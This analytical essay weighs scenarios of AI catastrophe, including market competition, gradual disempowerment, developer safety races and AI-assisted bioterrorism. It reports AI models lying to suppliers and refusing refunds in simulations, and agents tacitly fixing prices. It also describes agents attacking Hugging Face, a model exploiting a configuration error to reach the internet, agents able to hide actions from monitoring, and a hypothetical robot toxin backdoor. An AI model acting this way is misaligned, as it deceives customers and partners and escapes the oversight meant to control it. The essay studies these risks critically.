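The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 fits premise 3 fairly well. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. If Anthropic stopped the model from forming cartels because outsiders had noticed them, this matches Steinhardt's expectation that companies fix the obvious problems while others remain. But Anthropic may have changed the model for other reasons, and a developer that can remove one bad behavior between versions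 can perhaps remove others.

### When rivals stop competing

Models can also avoid competition without exchanging a single message. Fish and colleagues had two AI agents set prices for two similar products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. The instructions told it to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. In the simplest version of the market, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

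q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

Under this formula, a firm that lowers its price attracts customers from its rival as well as people who would otherwise buy nothing. If both firms charge about 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 34 per round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41 and the other's profit falls to 20. If both keep cutting until neither can gain by changing its price alone, they reach the competitive price of about 1.47 and earn only 22 each.

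Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions for GPT-4. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets. When the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist. Prices were lower when the instructions also mentioned that lower prices usually sell more.

The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. Agents using the newer GPT-5.2 also charged high prices.

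This supports premise 3, because the agents made no agreement that a regulator could find. A US Justice Department official warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report, but prosecutors would still need evidence. The result is less helpful for premise 4. Two agents that protect each other's profits are cheating their customers, but they aren't trying to destroy each other and have little reason to.

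Collusion between AI agents may also be hard to maintain in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that similar agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when agents had access to different data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but differences in model size didn't.

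How a company sets up its agent can matter just as much. Bichler and colleagues studied a market with identical products, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that chose a new price every round and saw their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Prices fell toward the competitive level when the agents competing with each other received only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plans every 25 rounds. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

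### How far simulated markets can stand in for real ones

Most of these experiments leave out the people who normally stop misconduct. In the vending competition, the simulated management accepted complaints but never acted on them. A real supplier who discovers a false quote may refuse to deal with the company again, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can dispute the charge with their bank. The tests therefore probably exaggerate how profitable misconduct would be. But they also offer few chances for serious misconduct, since a vending machine operator can't bribe a safety inspector or take over a newspaper.

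The models also detected that they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. If he is right, a model that lies because it treats its situation as a simulation might also lie when the consequences are real.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Adams and others, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that companies using AI pricing increased their markups faster than companies that didn't. This could reflect weaker competition, but the AI may also have been better at judging what customers would pay, or companies with growing markups may have been more likely to buy such software.

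Together, the experiments make the first three premises fairly believable and partially support the fourth. Under commercial pressure, models at least sometimes lie, fix prices and break promises. None of the experiments tested whether these habits amount to a lasting drive to weaken competitors.

### From hard bargaining to an army of robots

No experiment has shown anything close to premise 5. Opus 5 threatened its rivals with a price war, but a price war is still a way of making money. A system that kills people to remove competition would have to value removing competitors for its own sake, or expect violence to be profitable and go unpunished. In Steinhardt's scenario, this happens because one company makes its system too ruthless. But a system that moved gradually in that direction would presumably first commit crimes that people notice, such as sabotaging factories or blackmailing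 executives.

The robot plan then works only if the system succeeds at several difficult steps in a row. It has to make advances in robotics, miniaturization, chemical engineering and manufacturing, lower the cost of autonomous robots by several orders of magnitude, and build into them a way of producing a deadly toxin that no inspector recognizes. Hundreds of millions of households have to buy the robots before anyone discovers the secret. Finally, the robots have to defeat armies, even though they need charging and probably a network to coordinate them.

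The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that the weapon would stay secret. Suppose people buy 300 million robots, and repairers, hobbyists or rival companies take apart one in every 100,000, for a total of 3,000 inspections. If each inspection has a 0.1% chance of revealing the weapon, the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Steinhardt would reply that the inspections aren't independent. In his story, the weapon relies on chemistry that the AI understands better than people do, so every inspector could miss it for the same reason. He also points out that someone designing a backdoor has much more freedom than someone looking for it, and that a backdoor in Yahoo's servers didn't become public for many years.

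That is a good answer if the inspectors are people. But the story begins with many companies that all have powerful AI systems. Companies losing customers to the robots would have good reason to have their own systems examine a robot. The weapon would stay hidden only if one system were far ahead of all the others, and the story doesn't explain how it got so far ahead.

### Losing influence without a villain

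*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without robots or an AI system that plans a takeover. It considers why the economy serves people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because somebody pays you to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labor.

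People also influence the economy deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the company needs its customers' money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and cultures depend on people in similar ways, and that this dependence has kept them more or less in line with what people want. No government or culture has yet existed without this dependence, so no one knows how one would behave.

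AI could gradually remove companies' dependence on people through decisions that may each be reasonable and legal. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for their staff and pay taxes on their work, while AI systems come with few such costs. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with even fewer people to hire.

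In a milder version of this scenario, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is growing. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and they count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

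A natural objection is that people would still be in charge. Shareholders could replace an AI system just as they replace a chief executive. Courts could fine a company or break it up, and voters could elect a government that taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. None of them would have to understand every decision the AI makes.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that all these safeguards would weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that money influencing politicians and public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, and it could use AI to influence what they think. Owners could keep their legal rights but lose real control, because AI systems would make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to follow.

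This reply explains why intervening would get harder, but not why people would fail to act early, while employers and governments still need them. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia's government gets much of its revenue from oil, and its citizens have little say in politics. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. This suggests that the laws and institutions in place before the money arrives matter a great deal.

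The reply is also less convincing about owners than about voters. If a few thousand shareholders keep control of the AI systems, most people could lose their influence, but humanity would not. That would be a terrible concentration of power, and it would call for different remedies from a world in which no human is in control.

The argument also depends on continued progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalls while AI still needs people to run a business, companies and governments will go on depending on people. The 15 money-losing businesses suggest that AI still needs people today.

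Each step of the gradual version is easier to believe than those in Steinhardt's story, because it needs no hidden weapon or violent plan. It is harder to believe that the loss would be permanent. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, societies have treated people appallingly before, but those societies still relied on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. An economy that ran without human work could fail to meet those needs for much longer. There should be some warning, since labor's share of income would have to fall a long way from 60% before such an economy existed.

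## Whether competition makes AI developers cut safety

Steinhardt's competition story is about companies that use AI, but the companies that build it compete too. Many people who worry about AI expect this competition to make developers careless. Safety work takes time, and the first company to release a better model gains the most customers. If the model causes a disaster, people outside the company bear most of the harm. So each developer does less safety work than they would all prefer.

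Competition can lead developers to skip safety tests even when they all see the problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that a month of extra testing lowers the risk of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The test prevents $100 million in damage on average, but the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, so the test is worth $10 million to it. If it tests alone, it loses $50 million in sales to its rival. If both companies test, customers can't switch to a rival that skipped the test, and each company loses only $5 million. Both would be better off if both tested than if neither did, but each does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does.

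Safety measures can take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its model.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

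A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it minds the other team winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the other team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also the chance that its AI works. If the other team stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the team that lost. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

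s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety, s, that gives its rival no reason to overtake. This is its lead divided by the enmity between them, s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.6, but winning that way would be worth 0.6 to it, and losing is worth the same (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), so it has no reason to try.

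Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as dropping all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
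| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more enmity between them. More surprisingly, it becomes safer when teams know less about capabilities. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety will change who wins. Usually it won't, and the team will only have made its own AI more dangerous. A team that knows it is narrowly behind can tell how much safety to cut to get ahead, so the leader has to cut safety first to keep its lead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk.

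The model is deliberately simple, and real developers differ from its teams. They release new models every few months, so nobody wins permanently. Some safety work also helps a company compete, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. And several companies can make money at once, which in the model amounts to low enmity. OpenAI describes the market this way in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company rejects the idea of a race with a single winner.

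Later work dropped the assumption that a team chooses its safety level only once. In a 2025 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, development is safe as long as the AI is no more capable than its developer can handle. Safety research raises that limit, and ordinary AI research brings the AI closer to it. Tests can show that a developer is about to cross the limit, but this helps only if the developer can stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this model to argue that a race makes much existing safety research less valuable, since knowing that it should stop is little help to a company that would lose too much by stopping.

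### Promises that depend on rivals

Two developers have adopted rules similar to the formula s = Δ/e, in which how careful a developer is depends on how far ahead it is. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

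OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, the company was rewriting the document in August 2026, so this clause may not last.

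Both clauses have a reasonable defense. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so they could all lower their standards while each sincerely believes it is the careful one. A clause that permits lower standards doesn't prove that a company has used it.

Anthropic has also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The warning appears in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large the effect is.

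### Pauses and a shelved model

The same two companies also provide the best evidence against the argument. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff couldn't continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

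In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted at most about four weeks and perhaps less than two, because NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier reports gave 20 September.

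Late that month OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic had released two new models in the meantime, so calling off the release somewhat weakened OpenAI's position against its main rival.

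Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, and longer if he wasn't satisfied with its safety by then. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others would follow.

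Six weeks is a meaningful delay in this industry. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, a six-week delay would erase between 12% and 23% of an American company's lead over China.

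But the delay is small compared with how much the company has sped up. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated, the company would make about 20 months of progress at the old rate in a year, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of that year. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown.

### Why the developers slowed down

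If these companies slowed down because of incidents, their caution may fade as people forget the incidents. If they slowed down for customers, their caution will cover only the faults that customers notice.

The most obvious explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that incidents prompted them. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, staff let the tests continue despite an alert, but in August, after the attack, the company stopped work that didn't meet its new standards. OpenAI says the changes weren't only a response to the attack, which is plausible because it was also worried about Astra's hacking ability. Still, its behavior changed sharply after the attack, and a company that waits for incidents before acting will do little to prevent a disaster that has never happened, such as an engineered pandemic.

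Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the pauses, though no public document shows that it did. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each of them could sue. But the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against the disasters in Steinhardt's stories, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion would lose no more from causing $100 trillion in damage than from causing $1 trillion.

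Customers' needs were probably much of the reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. A business that pays for an agent to update a spreadsheet would have the same complaint. Holding the model back was good for safety, but it was also ordinary quality control, which competition encourages.

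Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in it. He is describing his own strategy, so this isn't independent evidence. The mechanism also works only for practices that job applicants can see and care about.

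Conscience is the hardest explanation to test. Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate, because Amodei says no incident caused it and customers gain nothing from waiting. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Still, the schedule probably did change, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there could bring legal trouble.

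Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The stock also joined a major index that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the delay.

Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic was willing to accept a real loss, but it did so while it was ahead, when the race model predicts that a developer has room to be careful.

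The pauses show that competition leaves developers some room for safety, but they don't show that developers do enough. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. A stronger test would be whether a developer holds back a finished model for several months while an equally good competing model is on sale and no recent incident is in the news.

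### The case for racing and the case against it

Some people accept that a race lowers safety and still think their country should race. The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, describe four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage, including a military one, over everyone else; it matters greatly who that is; and a rival, typically China, is racing or soon will be.

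Supporters also argue that slowing down AI would slow down safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and those models can increasingly help with the research. They add that aligned AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so people would lose out with every year of delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the supporters' reasoning by assigning points to the possible outcomes for two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

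They then argue that a shared race is worse than this. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Technical research can't solve every problem, since a perfectly obedient AGI could still help a dictator or frighten a rival into a preventive war. A race also leaves less time to develop laws and treaties. They therefore lower the value of a shared race from 2 points to 1.

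This change doesn't affect the choice, because 1 point is still better than 0. Racing would stop being the best response only if a shared race were worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, but they set the possibility aside. Their argument relies instead on a country being able to influence whether its rival races. They think that if one country races, the other is more likely to join, and that cooperation and perhaps careful threats can prevent a race.

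They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A small lead may not be enough if progress is gradual, and big leads are hard to keep. A well-equipped state can probably steal a model, since AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. A country that expects to lose might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centers.

A 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, a center for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, includes arguments on both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses two of its essays. In one, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable, because better information and calmer judgment might prevent wars that start through misunderstanding.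 In the other, political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures that protect a country's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country has less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it.

Rendall and colleagues reply to Kreps that a race could make misunderstandings worse. Satellites can't count AI the way they count missiles, so each side may believe that it is stronger. Leaders might also give AI control over nuclear launches to save time. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. They add that the United States might lose the race, and that people might lose control of the AI whoever wins. They don't think China is yet trying to reach superintelligence first. If it isn't, an American attempt to get there first could prompt China to compete.

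Amodei's position lies between the two camps. He wants to slow AI development, but he thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to build leading models to set an example, which pushes other companies to go faster as well as to copy its safety practices. The example is not worth the added speed if Anthropic's practices are inadequate. thezvi adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

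The case against racing is strongest when a country can still choose whether to start a race. It is much less useful as guidance for a government with good evidence that its rival is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what a government should do in that situation.

### Attempts to slow down together

If each developer is careless because the others are, they should all gain from a common rule. OpenAI makes this argument itself. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared standards. It had paused without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards.

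In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, democratic governments and the industry would jointly regulate the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. The last two steps require government action, but Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

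On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that fears that its rivals will ignore it still has the same reason to cut safety.

On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests.

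Perplexity is hard to base an agreement on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own progress on perplexity, but the numbers come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. A developer near the limit could therefore dispute the measurement instead of stopping.

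Publishing scores also makes capabilities more visible, which can raise or lower the risk in the race model. Developers already know roughly how good their own models are, so publishing moves them from the second column of the table above to the third. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, publishing lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With enmity of 1, it makes no difference. If enmity is 1 and capability counts for twice as much as in the table, publishing raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

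The model suggests that publishing capabilities without an agreement on safety could do harm, especially between bitter rivals who are closely matched. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI should publish, because such an agreement needs a measure that everyone can see. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow, and they warn that secrecy makes such agreements harder.

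### What binds a developer

Developers can withdraw most of these promises. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before the company uses a new leading model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major frontier training run, but calls a full version of such documents an aspiration.

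A few obligations have legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points out that state attorneys general obtained safety commitments from the company when it restructured. According to the group, these cover the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI is accountable for them. This gives officials a way to intervene, but only at OpenAI.

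Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million. That would hardly matter to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. The law may still have some effect by making it embarrassing to break a published rule, but a company can also change the rule and explain why.

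Amodei now says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside every leading developer. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. The government would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say where those thresholds should be.

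Such a law would deal with the problem in the race model more directly than voluntary promises do, because a company that waits 90 days loses nothing to a rival that has to wait just as long. The law would also suit Anthropic, since established companies can afford inspections more easily than new ones, but Amodei would exempt smaller developers. Competition from abroad is a harder problem because an American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer. The law's supporters would have to accept losing some of the American lead or reach an agreement with China.

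None of these rules would stop someone who steals a finished model. Anthropic cited better protection against such theft as one reason for its delay, and Steinhardt's bioterrorism scenario begins with a stolen model.

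## A terrorist group that makes a pandemic virus

The stolen model in Steinhardt's fourth story is a descendant of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Unlike AlphaFold, it also understands language and knows the biological literature. The story works only if all of these things are true:

1. A terrorist group wants to kill a large part of humanity, or to be able to threaten to.
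2. It gets hold of a very capable AI model for biology.
3. It recruits a few trained biologists.
4. With the model's help, they design a virus that is deadlier, more infectious and harder to control than natural ones.
5. They can make it in a small hidden laboratory.
6. For two years nobody notices them, and they don't infect themselves.
7. Once released, the virus spreads faster than health services can respond.

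Steinhardt found this the least plausible of his four stories. It is also the only one in which the AI never goes further than people intended. The model helps whoever uses it, so better alignment with its user's wishes would make things worse.

The second premise may become the easiest to satisfy, because open-weight models keep improving and a group can download one instead of having to steal a closed model.

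The scenario ends with the group threatening to release the virus. Such a group presumably wants something in return, so it need not want everybody dead, and that makes the first premise easier to believe. But by making a threat, the group also warns governments, which can start looking for the laboratory and preparing hospitals.

### What the biologists thought

The two biologists Steinhardt consulted doubted this exact scenario mainly because of the fourth premise. Even a model that is very good at biology will make some mistakes. Drug developers find their mistakes by testing on people, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail. A terrorist group can't test a virus on people and improve it without giving itself away, so its design would have to be nearly right the first time.

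The comparison with drugs is inexact because a weapon doesn't have to help people or avoid harming them. But the virus in the story has to spread among people better than natural viruses do, and laboratory work can't fully predict whether it will.

AI has made some progress on design since 2023. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could help researchers develop new treatments. The scientists could test their designs on bacteria in the laboratory, but the terrorists would have no safe way to test theirs on people.

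Steinhardt left out the scenarios that the biologists found more feasible. These could kill 1% to 10% of the world's population, or roughly 80 million to 800 million people, though this estimate is very uncertain. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 killed about 15 million people in its first two years.

Steinhardt had good reason not to give future attackers ideas. A group with some skill but no workable plan would gain much more from reading one than an ordinary reader would, and nobody can take back a plan once it is public.

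Because these other scenarios are unpublished, however, readers can't count the difficult steps in them or tell whether they need AI at all. Readers have only the opinion of two people, reported by a third. That is enough to justify taking the danger more seriously than the published story alone would, but not enough to quantify it. Specialists could check such scenarios in private and publish only their conclusions, although everyone else would then have to trust them.

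The death of 10% of humanity wouldn't in itself be a catastrophe in Steinhardt's sense, but he suggests that a virus that quickly killed 20% of people could destabilize society in ways that are hard to recover from. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its population in the 14th century. But most Europeans then got their food from nearby fields, while a modern city depends on thousands of people who run power plants, drive trucks and treat water.

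### Who would want to do this

Most terrorist groups have political goals, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a pandemic would kill their own supporters too. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader predicted the end of the world. In the 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody with them. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

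So at least one group with money and followers has wanted to kill on a very large scale. That makes the first premise believable, but we can't tell from one example how often such groups appear.

Barak points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that cyberattacks are commonplace while biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare. Nobody has used biological weapons in a major way since the Second World War, even though several states had large programs. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) attributes this partly to difficulty, but also to the taboo against such weapons and the existence of nuclear ones. AI could reduce the difficulty without changing the taboo. How much this would matter depends on how much of the rarity each factor explains, which nobody knows.

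One person can also have both the skill and the intent. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a biologist himself and didn't need to recruit one. But anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the letters couldn't have started a pandemic.

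### Skills that are hard to write down

Aum's biological program failed even though it had money. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that producing a weapon takes more than the right information and expertise, because success also depends on how a program organizes and manages its people. She finds that the same organizational and management problems held back large state programs, South Africa's smaller one and Aum's.

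In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge, especially tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but can't write this down well enough for a beginner to do it. Biologists have the same trouble explaining how they know that cells look healthy. She says people tend to think of biological weapons as they do of nuclear ones, where the hard part is getting the material. Much of the equipment and material in biology has civilian uses and is easy to buy, so they conclude that the weapons are easy to make.

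Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a young Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning a single technique that students learn about in school. He mastered it there but couldn't repeat it when he went home. His colleagues suspected that a difference in the water was the cause.

Another of her examples comes from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements so good that Western scientists thought they had made them up. Later a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory how to get them. Both sides greased a thread for the measurement, but the Russians used oil from human skin instead of animal grease. The British still needed about a year to match the results, and they kept trying because they had seen that it was possible. The terrorists in Steinhardt's scenario would not have that encouragement, because nobody has made a virus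 like theirs.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how long this learning can take even for excellent scientists. In the 1970s the government set up a facility called Vector and staffed it with leading virologists. They spent their first five years learning skills that civilian work hadn't taught them, although experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. Veterans of the American program, which started with no such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

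Steinhardt gives his group two years for all of its work. If its members had as much to learn as Vector's staff, they would have to learn at least two and a half times as fast, even if they spent the full two years learning. Compared with the American program, they would have to learn ten times as fast.

One objection is that biology has changed enormously since the 1970s, and students now routinely do work that once required specialists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools solve some problems and create others, which only an experienced user can recognize. Iraq and Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found them still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. When a drug-design program listed tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons, she pointed out that nobody had made any of them.

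Her interviewer wasn't fully convinced, because this argument might only mean that new technology takes longer to become dangerous. She agreed that she couldn't rule out AI ever helping someone make a biological weapon. But she doubted that a machine could learn to tell whether cells are healthy, and thought a human would always have to be involved somewhere.

She gave the interview no later than January 2024, when George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, published a summary of it. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. According to Hindustan Times, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and reduced the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The experiment suggests that AI can do some of the trial and error that she considers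 so important, at least with expensive equipment and a company's staff to maintain it.

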